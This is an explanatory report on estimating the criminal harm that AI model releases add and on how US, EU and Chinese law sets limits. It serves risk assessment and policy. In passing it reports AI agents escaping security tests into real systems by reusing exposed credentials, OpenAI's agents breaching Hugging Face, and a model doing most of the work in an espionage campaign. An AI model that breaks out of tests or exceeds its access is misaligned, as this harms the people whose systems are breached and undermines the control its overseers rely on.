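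ARTEX explains the rise better than GPT-6 Astra does, although OpenAI released Astra in the month the rise began. ARTEX had appeared shortly before, and the attackers using it mostly chose models much cheaper than Astra. Of the three kinds of uplift, the present wave therefore seems to involve mostly more attempts, perhaps with somewhat better odds of success for people who had little skill.

This weakens the case for treating a score on ExploitBench or Zero Energy as a measure of current harm. A cheap model might score low on a test for zero-days even though thousands of attackers could use it to look for old passwords. A developer worried about this kind of misuse would do better to measure how many ordinary, poorly defended networks a model can break into for $1,000.

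The finding has limits, because the NCSC published no figures and some of the AI-assisted attacks may have replaced attacks that the same gangs used to make by hand. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* that, as late as 3 November, experts had not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws being discovered.

The NCSC can also count only the attacks that someone notices. It describes the current tools as noisy and easy to detect. A careful spy with a zero-day and a better model would leave fewer traces, so clumsy attacks will be overrepresented among those detected. The 2025 espionage campaign came to light because Anthropic could see what its own model was doing, which nobody can do for an open model running on the attacker's computer.

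Finally, cheap models are improving. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to six months, down from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. AISI warned that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability, but the NCSC expects open models to reach abilities comparable to the Astra models' during 2027. A test of a closed model today may therefore be a reasonable forecast of what ordinary criminals will have in a year, even if it explains little of what they are doing now.

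A closed developer can look for resellers and stolen keys among its own accounts, and misuse through them counts towards its residual harm, unlike misuse of open models.

### Patching against the clock

Defenders have the same models and are already finding flaws quickly. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Many of these were probably minor, and Horne did not say how many AI had found, but he credited AI with speeding up discovery and repair. Models can also find mistakes in how an organisation has set up its systems. AISI spent two weeks using them to search a test version of its own cloud platform, and they helped it find and fix several real problems.

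A patch protects only those who install it. It also reveals where the flaw was, so attackers can study it and target anyone who has not updated. ExploitBench measures almost exactly this skill, since it gives the model the patch along with the flawed code.

Suppose a company takes 14 days to install a security patch. If attackers need 10 days to turn the patch into an exploit, the company is exposed for 4 days. If a model does it in 12 hours, the exposure lasts 13.5 days, more than three times as long, although the company's own security is no worse than before. It would have to install the patch within 12 hours to avoid any exposure. The NCSC now asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days.

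Few organisations can do this safely, because updates sometimes break things. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) mentions an upgrade that led to a nationwide halt on US flights in November. An FBI official said the halt had no apparent connection to ARTEX. A hospital has good reason to test an update before installing it on the machines that run its wards.

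Patching also doesn't protect against stolen passwords or careless settings. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of the tests and into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Even very capable models may use simple methods when those are enough to get in.

### Whether attack or defence gains

For now, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, starting from the maxim that all problems in attack are technical ones (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker whose agent crashes a server loses one target out of thousands, while a defender's agent that shuts down the payroll by mistake causes the kind of damage it was meant to prevent.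 A person therefore usually has to approve the defending agent's actions, and the approval may take longer than the attack.

The FBI's December notice recommends narrowing this gap by letting software isolate a machine or cancel a stolen password immediately and having staff review the decision afterwards. This speeds up the response but means acting on some false alarms, which seems a good trade for actions that are easy to reverse.

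In the long run, AI may favour defenders because software makers can search their own code before anyone else sees it. Suppose a new program contains 100 exploitable flaws and the best available model can find 80 of them. If the maker runs that model before release and fixes what it finds, an attacker with the same model will find very little. The attacker would need a better model than the maker had, and makers can often get the best models first. If AI developers give defenders early access, defenders could use the months before open models catch up to repair software. FutureScot describes an NCSC plan along these lines, in which one set of AI agents looks for weaknesses and another contains attacks as they happen.

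This argument works best for software with a well-funded maker and automatic updates, such as a browser. It works badly for an old factory controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business, or for the software in a clinic with no security staff. Most flaws in those systems will go unfixed, while the cost of finding them keeps falling. New code also brings new flaws, and a maker that saves money by not looking for them gives the advantage back to attackers.

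The balance may therefore tip towards defence for large technology companies while still moving towards attack for small organisations and old equipment. An average across all targets could show no change even as hospitals and local councils suffered much more. Estimating uplift separately for well-defended and poorly defended targets, and dating each estimate, would be safer. By December 2026 the NCSC considered any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

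## Calculating the expected harm of a release

Researchers measure uplift in clicks per email, hours per break-in or tasks solved, but a limit such as $10 million a year requires a figure in dollars. The usual way to get one is to multiply four quantities:

Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

"Expected" harm is the average loss over all the ways a year could turn out, weighted by how likely each one is. The loss in any particular year may be much higher or lower.

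### A worked example

Suppose 200 criminal groups break into small companies to steal data. Without AI, each group makes 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. A new model then attracts another 100 groups, doubles the number of attempts each group can make and raises the success rate to 3%.

| | Without AI | With the model, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
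| Groups | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per group | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 900 |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $20 million | $90 million |

The model adds $70 million a year in losses. No input more than doubled, but the loss is 4.5 times as large because the increases multiply (1.5 × 2 × 1.5). If $10 million of added loss is tolerable, the safeguards must prevent the other $60 million, or about 86% of the increase.

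That 86% is a share of losses. A filter that blocks 86% of malicious requests could prevent a much smaller share of losses, for example if the groups reword the requests it blocks.

The answer also depends on inputs that are hard to measure. The next table changes only the success rate with the model:

| Chance of success with the model | Expected annual loss | Added by the model | Share that safeguards must prevent |
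|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $60 million | $40 million | 75% |
| 3% | $90 million | $70 million | 86% |
| 4% | $120 million | $100 million | 90% |
| 6% | $180 million | $160 million | 94% |

The difference between 86% and 94% in the last column is large in practice. Safeguards that prevent 86% of the added loss just meet the limit if the success rate is 3%. If the rate is really 6%, the same safeguards leave about $23 million of added loss, more than twice the limit. The two rates would be hard to tell apart in a trial of 100 attempts, which would produce about three successes at the lower rate and about six at the higher.

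Errors in several inputs compound just as real increases do. If each of the four figures is 50% too high, the result is about five times the true value.

### Nine kinds of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) was one of the first systematic attempts to fill in this formula for real attacks. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk, led and published the study.

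The study covers nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. In the simplest, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 gets a company to pay a genuine invoice into the wrong account. In the most advanced, a leading state's hackers steal missile and aircraft designs from a defence contractor. The others cover ransomware, data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, floods of traffic that knock websites offline, and sabotage of electricity companies.

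Murray and colleagues left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. This was sensible, given how much work each one took, but it means the nine scenarios are not a representative sample of cybercrime and do not add up to a total for all of it.

### How the chain of steps works

The study's fullest example is ransomware attacks on companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. The attackers are gangs of about ten people who rent their ransomware from a larger criminal operation. Murray and colleagues first estimated the losses without AI.

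To count the gangs, they started from about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware and assumed that 200 were gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those attackers both stole and locked data, and that 29% of that group got in through software flaws. This left about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten.

Murray and colleagues used a source that put the share of gangs that both steal and lock data at about 40%. Another source they considered found stolen data in 83% of ransomware cases. Using the 83% figure would have given about 19 gangs and nearly doubled the estimated loss, although some of those gangs may have stolen data without locking it.

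The study then divides each attack into nine steps that can fail, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics. The chance of success is, for example, 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges and 65% for moving through the network. Each of the nine steps has at least a 50% chance of success, but multiplying the chances together gives only a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds, or about one in 16.

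The chance at each step is *conditional*, meaning it assumes the attacker has completed the previous step. This matters because a company that is easy to attack at one step is often easy to attack at the next. Suppose attackers have a 90% chance at each of two steps against half of all companies, and a 10% chance at each step against the other half. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. But attackers who complete the first step are mostly inside badly defended companies, so their chance at the second is 82%, and the chance of completing both is 50% × 82%, or 41%.

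Long chains also magnify small improvements. If a model raised each of the nine chances by a tenth, for example from 50% to 55%, the overall success rate would rise from 6.4% to about 15%.

Murray and colleagues estimated the average damage per successful attack at $165,000 in ransom, including the 70% of victims who pay nothing, and $650,000 in recovery costs. Ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% success rate and about $800,000 of damage per success, cause losses of about $102 million a year.

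As a check, they scaled up the gangs' ransom income to cover everyone who rents ransomware. This gave about $600 million a year, reasonably close to one count of worldwide ransom payments in 2024, which was $813 million. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage. The recovery costs may be too high, because they come from a security company's survey that asked victims about their most significant attack.

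### From test scores to criminal success

Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI changes each of these figures, using two benchmarks as evidence: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that people had reported to companies for a reward. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine that criminals had a model able to solve a particular task and all the easier ones. The experts estimated, for example, how often such criminals would get into a company's network. With these estimates, anyone can use a new model's benchmark score to look up the matching risk.

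Real models don't fit this ranking neatly. The best BountyBench result that the study used came from an OpenAI system that found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Murray and colleagues converted this into the ability to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. But the system found only two of those 14, and three much harder ones, so the estimates describe a model with rather different abilities.

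Some of the links between the benchmarks and the crimes are also weak. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so Murray and colleagues based their estimates for ransom negotiation on Cybench, partly because it includes cryptography puzzles. They acknowledge that this is not ideal.

### Two rounds of estimates

Nine of the 43 human experts whom the study approached made estimates for the ransomware scenario. For each factor and level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Each expert gave 50 such sets of estimates. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their estimates separately.

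Some experts thought that better AI would bring new gangs into ransomware. Others replied that the main barrier is getting accepted by an established operation, not technical skill. LockBit, once the most active of these operations, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

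Murray and colleagues used human estimates for only one of the nine scenarios because collecting them for all nine would have taken too long. For the other eight, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The experts' estimates were combined by *Monte Carlo sampling*. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get a total loss. Many thousands of repetitions show how likely different totals are. Drawing every value in a run from the same expert keeps that person's pessimism about the number of gangs together with their pessimism about damage. Mixing the experts would let high and low values cancel out and make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

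### A range from $9 million to $1.7 billion

For the ransomware scenario, the middle 90% of results from the simulated experts' estimates put annual losses with the AI of October 2025 between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom, so the estimate could not show whether losses would exceed a limit of, say, $100 million.

In seven of the nine scenarios, average losses were higher with AI than without it, and amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. The study had left out scenarios where AI seemed unlikely to matter, so most of the remaining ones were likely to show an increase.

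Losses fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time would slow or mislead skilled attackers. But the method caused part of the fall, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the highest values and lowered the average. The result is poor evidence that AI hinders spies, especially since Anthropic had reported a month earlier that Claude did most of the tactical work in a Chinese espionage campaign.

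No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, partly because the simulated experts expected gangs to hold back for fear of the police. The attacks of autumn 2026 cast some doubt on this, since British officials attributed the rise to tools that made attempts very cheap. But the rise could also have come from more attackers rather than more attempts by each.

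Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario, and their estimates of the total increase in harm could differ more than tenfold, with the humans' estimates higher. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Multiplying two inputs that are each 70% lower gives a result about 11 times smaller. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but if the humans were, the eight scenarios that rely on simulated experts probably understate the risk.

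Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers had unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders did not improve, so their figures describe harm before safeguards. To estimate the harm that remains with safeguards in place, they suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets past them. In the invented example, a chance of one in seven would reduce the added loss from $70 million to $10 million.

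### A Bayesian network for phishing

SaferAI's models are a form of *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that show which influence which. Each variable has a set of possible states, whose probabilities depend on the variables that point to that variable. When someone enters new evidence about one variable, the network updates the probabilities of the others.

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, sketched such a network for phishing in January 2026. Its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The attacker-side variables include how well AI writes, how believable the email is and what kind of criminal sends it. The defender-side variables include how many malicious emails the filters catch and how quickly defenders adapt.

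Some of the evidence would come from tests of models, which would show how well the models write and how easily criminals can get round their refusals. Reports on criminal markets would show which AI services attackers can buy and at what price. Studies of employees would show whether training still works against AI-written emails, and tests of filters would compare how well they catch personalised emails and ordinary phishing.

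The Berkeley network is only an illustration and does not calculate a result, but a smaller network with invented numbers shows how the calculation would work. Suppose AI raises the share of phishing emails that are believable from 30% to 80%. A company's filter lets through 20% of believable emails and 10% of crude ones. Employees open 25% of the believable emails that reach them and 5% of the crude ones.

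| | Share of phishing emails that employees open |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.85% |
| With AI | 4.1% |
| With AI and a filter that lets through only 5% of believable emails | 1.1% |

AI more than doubles the company's exposure, but the better filter reduces it to below its level before AI. Analysts can use a network to compare defences before anyone pays for them. They can also use it to work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. For example, if half of all phishing emails were written with AI, these figures imply that about 69% of the opened ones were.

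Networks can combine expert opinion with data by treating the opinion as a small sample. Suppose an expert estimates that employees open 25% of believable emails, and the network counts this as 25 opened out of 100. If a trial then finds that employees opened 60 out of 400, the combined estimate is 85 out of 500, or 17%. The expert's influence shrinks as more data are added.

Jackson and colleagues do not name a threshold, although their review of developers' existing thresholds criticised the lack of probabilities. One technical reason is that there is no standard method for converting test results into the probabilities that a network needs. Another reason is that they regard the definition of intolerable risk as "a societal, not statistical, challenge", which even a perfect network could not resolve. A network could estimate that employees will open 4.1% of phishing emails, but an opened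 email is still several steps from a loss, and people would still have to decide whether that rate is too high.

### Estimates that are hard to check

Nobody can check forecasts of the harm from AI releases the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain. The official crime figures are too noisy to show how much crime any one release added.

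*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains why better records are slow to appear. Developers disclose little about how people use their models, public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, and the different kinds of record are hard to link. The baseline also includes little data on how often attacks fail because, as Murray and colleagues note, criminals mostly publicise their successes and victims often conceal attacks.

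Murray and colleagues had no outcomes to compare their experts' estimates with, so they could not test whether the estimates were accurate. They could only test whether the experts' confidence was reasonable given how much they disagreed. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The researchers measured this with a correlation, where 1 would mean that the experts furthest from the group always gave the widest ranges and 0 would mean no relationship. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were barely less confident when their best guesses were far from the group's.

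Parts of an estimate are easier to check than the total. Researchers can measure how often employees open an email or how long a model takes to break into a test computer network. Jackson and colleagues also suggest giving a network only the evidence available before a known incident and checking whether it predicts what happened. This is a good idea, but there are still so few well-documented incidents that a network could pass this test by luck.

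### Criminals who adapt and disasters that are rare

The simple formula treats its inputs as independent, but attackers and defenders respond to each other. In the invented example, doubling the number of attempts might alert defenders and keep the success rate at 2%, making the loss $60 million instead of $90 million. Or the gangs might find a better method and push the loss well above $90 million.

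Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware gang Cl0p used to steal data and lock it, but now it increasingly just steals it, so a model of the older method would describe fewer and fewer of its attacks. The harm from entirely new crimes is even harder to estimate. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium processing plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and it stays zero after any percentage increase.

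Average harm is also hard to estimate when a few disasters could cause most of the damage. Suppose the model in the example also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs $50 billion. This adds $50 million to the expected annual loss, but there is a 99% chance of no such attack in ten years. Someone who puts the annual chance at 1 in 10,000 would add only $5 million, and a decade of experience would be unlikely to show which estimate was right.

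In the human experts' estimates for ransomware, a minority of very large losses pulled the average total above at least three quarters of the sampled results. Murray and colleagues think their method probably handles such extremes badly, because they asked experts about averages and people find rare disasters hard to judge.

Limiting only the average loss would treat a small chance of catastrophe as equivalent to a steady stream of thefts. A better policy would also limit the chance of a very large loss, for example to no more than 1 in 1,000 per year for losses above $1 billion. Britain's safety regulator does something similar for industrial disasters. That chance would be no easier to estimate, but a release could exceed the second limit even if its average loss was low.

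### Benchmarks that run out

The saturation that made capture-the-flag tests uninformative also limits risk estimates. A model that barely completes every task and a far more capable one both score 100%, so any estimate based on the score is the same for both.

Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks well beyond the abilities of 2025 models and also estimated losses for an AI that could solve every task. For the ransomware scenario, this raised the estimated loss to between $30 million and $2.9 billion. By December 2026 these estimates were probably a better guide than the ones for October 2025, but they are the same for every model that can solve all the tasks, however capable it is beyond that.

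Switching to a harder benchmark means the experts have to redo all their estimates, and two rounds of estimates for one scenario take weeks or months. GPT-6 Astra saturated ExploitBench within four months, so estimates based on a new benchmark could be out of date soon after the experts finish them.

### What the numbers are good for

A figure such as $70 million is the product of several guesses, but readers can mistake it for a measurement. This is a good reason to publish the range and the inputs along with the result. Giving a number is still reasonable, because a committee that doesn't give one has also had to guess.

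Murray and colleagues defend their method mainly by arguing that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Suppose two experts accept every figure in the invented example except the 100 new groups. One thinks the model will attract them, and the other thinks recruitment depends on criminal contacts, which AI can't provide. The first expects $70 million of added loss and the second $40 million. The $30 million difference comes from one question, which investigators could study by tracking how many new groups appear and how they got started. If both experts had simply called the uplift "moderate", they might never have noticed that they disagreed.

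Rough numbers can also settle easy cases. If the limit is $10 million and the plausible range of harm is $1 million to $5 million, the release passes whichever expert is right. If the range is $50 million to $1 billion, it fails. When the limit falls inside the range, the numbers don't settle the case, and the policy needs a rule for whether uncertainty counts for or against release. For instance, requiring the 95th percentile to be below the limit is usually much stricter than requiring the average to be below it.

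### How nuclear risk assessment matured

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of a meltdown before enough meltdowns had happened to calculate a rate. They did it by breaking the accident down into more common failures, such as those of pumps and valves, whose rates they could estimate by observing thousands of these parts. A *fault tree* starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An *event tree* starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and traces what happens next, depending on whether each safety system works.

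*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies the same approach to AI. Assessors trace possible paths forward from causes and backward from effects, estimate the risk of each path, and record their reasoning and uncertainty.

The early nuclear estimates met objections much like those to AI risk models. The Reactor Safety Study, the first full assessment of American reactors, appeared in 1975. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that its general method was sound but that it greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk while regulators were focused on large pipe breaks.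 The accident revived interest in the method, which gradually became a normal part of nuclear regulation.

The early study was therefore more useful for finding neglected dangers than for its totals. SaferAI's models may be useful in the same way. Murray and colleagues recommend using them to set priorities rather than to judge whether a release meets a limit.

AI risk assessment may not mature as nuclear risk assessment did, though. Scammers and hackers look for ways around safeguards, whereas a pump that fails in a reactor isn't trying to defeat the safety system. Reactors stay in service for decades, which gives engineers time to collect data, while developers may replace a model within months. Nuclear operators also have to report serious failures to a regulator, but most reporting of AI incidents is voluntary.

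Differences in reporting are the easiest of these to remove. If developers, banks and police recorded attempts, successes and losses in a way that let them match their records, some inputs to the formula could be measured within a few years. The chance of a $50 billion attack would remain a matter of judgement for much longer.

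## Finding the limits the law sets

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the United States, the European Union or China caps the total losses that criminals may cause with a model, so they give a developer no limit to compare with its estimate of a release's expected harm. The American laws define a catastrophe and require large developers to plan for one, while the EU requires developers of the most capable models to write their own limits. Older laws on crime, banking and consumer protection cover ordinary losses, but they mostly make someone other than the developer pay.

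### The billion-dollar line in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in "a single incident", to the death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The law sets no probability, so each developer has to judge how likely such an incident must be before the risk is "material".

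The incident must also be of a particular kind. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts, and so does a model evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack, theft or extortion counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition therefore excludes crimes in which a person closely directs the model, however large the losses. North Korea's $1.5 billion theft from Bybit exceeded the dollar limit, but it would not have qualified even if the hackers had used a model as an assistant. A tool such as ARTEX is a harder case, because an attacker might do little more than choose the target.

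SB 53 also settles part of the argument about baselines. It excludes the risk from information already available to people in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", its term for a general-purpose model. So a developer can use a textbook with the same information as a baseline, but not a competitor's chatbot.

SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this covers about five to eight companies. Each must publish a framework that explains how the company identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities, and must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The law requires the company to follow its own framework, but doesn't prohibit it from releasing a model that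 could cause a catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, differs mainly in its deadlines and enforcement:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
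| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty, which only the attorney general can seek | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

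*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, reports that New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. The version legislators passed that June would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act has no such ban. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

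California officials said that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A breach that injures nobody usually has to cause more than $1 billion of damage to qualify. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

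### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm but gives no figure in euros. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

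Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could owe €600 million, hundreds of times the American penalty for a single violation. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so it can stop a release even though the Act sets no numerical limit on harm.

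A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess. One is cyber offence, which covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" and making it much easier for new attackers to start. Another is harmful manipulation, which might include very large-scale scams, though the wording seems aimed mainly at threats to elections and fundamental rights.

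The code then leaves each signatory to set its own criteria for accepting a risk, using measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The signatory has to justify the criteria, allow a margin for error and hold back any model whose risks don't meet them. The AI Office can dispute a weak justification, but the code gives it no figure to compare with the developer's.

The EU's reporting rules covered the Hugging Face breach, but California's did not. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that developers had to report that incident but might not have to report future ones. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. It adds that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. It recommends requiring both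 for sufficiently serious incidents, and extending mandatory reports to near misses.

### The Seoul promises and NIST's draft

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for a company that sets a very loose threshold or breaks its promise.

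SB 53 makes such promises partly enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its published framework can face a fine. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the complaint as a possible violation.

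NIST, the American standards agency, issued drafts of AI 800-1, its guidance on AI misuse, in July 2024 and January 2025. The guidance recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, decide how much misuse risk they can tolerate, measure that risk, and check before release that their safeguards are adequate. It doesn't set a tolerable level of risk, and companies don't have to follow it.

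A regulator could try to make such guidance stricter by requiring a developer to show that its estimated risk is below a limit. GovAI advises that comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds should not determine release decisions. If the estimates range as widely as those for ransomware losses, whether a developer passes could depend on which estimate it chooses.

### Government limits on releases

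The US government has also limited AI releases through informal requests. *Trump Pushes OpenAI to Stagger GPT-5.6 Release* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June 2026 after government requests. *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* (Washenko, 2026) says the restriction applied to the initial release. An informal request can work faster than a law, and officials can base it on classified evidence. But it needs no published threshold, so other developers can't know what would lead to the same treatment, and the public can't tell how much harm officials consider tolerable.

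Congress has considered more formal powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier House draft that would override state laws for three years. Either draft could remove the limits in SB 53 and the RAISE Act before anyone has tested them in court.

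In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. The practices that NIST and two security agencies published the next day are voluntary.

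China regulates model output more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for publicly available services that could influence public opinion. A technical standard issued in 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Numerical limits on both kinds of error are rare in AI regulation.

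Rates like these can permit many errors. If a million requests included 1,000 from criminals, a model that only just met both limits would answer 50 of the criminals' requests and refuse 49,950 honest ones. Most of the standard's questions concern banned political content and discrimination, so a good score is weak evidence about fraud or hacking. But the standard shows that a regulator can limit wrongful refusals and missed misuse together, which the American laws don't attempt.

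### Why $70 million of added losses escapes

In the invented loss case, a new model added $70 million a year to the damage from data theft through 700 more successful attacks, each costing a small company $100,000. The result would be much the same if the model helped scammers take $10,000 from each of 7,000 people.

| Instrument | Does the added $70 million reach its threshold? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | No. Each attack causes a ten-thousandth of the required damage, and people direct the attacks |
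| RAISE Act | No, for the same reasons |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Possibly. The model attracts 100 new criminal groups, which may count as cyber offence, but the developer writes the criteria for accepting the risk |
| Seoul commitments | Only if the company chose a threshold low enough |
| NIST AI 800-1 | It has no threshold, though the developer should consider the risk |
| China's 2024 standard | No. It grades answers and does not count losses |

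All 700 attacks together would reach only 7% of the American limit of $1 billion. The main obstacle, though, is that the limit applies to a single incident. A model that enabled 50,000 such attacks a year would cause $5 billion in losses, but no one attack would come anywhere near $1 billion. SB 53 does not define "a single incident", so a prosecutor might argue that one automated campaign against thousands of companies should count as one. That argument would be much harder to make for attacks by hundreds of unrelated gangs.

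Legislators had some reasons to focus on single catastrophes. A disaster that kills thousands of people may be impossible to reverse, while insurance and refunds can make up for many thefts. A large incident is also easier to investigate than thousands of small ones, most of which nobody reports. But a law can add up the damage from related attacks. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure if together they caused $500 million in damage.

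### Laws that reach ordinary losses

Criminal law applies to every one of the 700 attacks, but the attackers are often abroad and hard to catch. In the United States, wire fraud alone carries up to 20 years in prison, with no minimum loss. The developer is unlikely to be guilty too, because helping with a crime generally requires an intention to help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the group behind it use services open to everyone. A developer that knows some unidentified users are criminals would probably have a similar defence, but its position would be much weaker if it identified a gang and kept serving it.

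Bank reimbursement rules shift losses from scam victims to payment firms, even if nobody catches the criminal. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. If 700 victims each lost £100,000 in a single payment, the firms might have to refund up to £59.5 million of the £70 million. That would give them a strong reason to block suspicious transfers, but the developer whose model wrote the scam messages would pay nothing.

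These rules leave out cryptocurrency and international payments, which scammers can ask for instead. American rules are weaker. They generally protect customers from payments they did not authorise, but not from payments a scammer persuaded them to make. This helps explain why the largest banks behind Zelle refunded so few scam victims.

Consumer protection law comes closest to limiting what a developer may allow. Under US federal law, a business practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Since 1980, the FTC's policy has been that a small harm to many people can count as substantial. In principle, the agency could add up thousands of scam losses and compare them with a model's benefits, which the catastrophe laws don't provide for.

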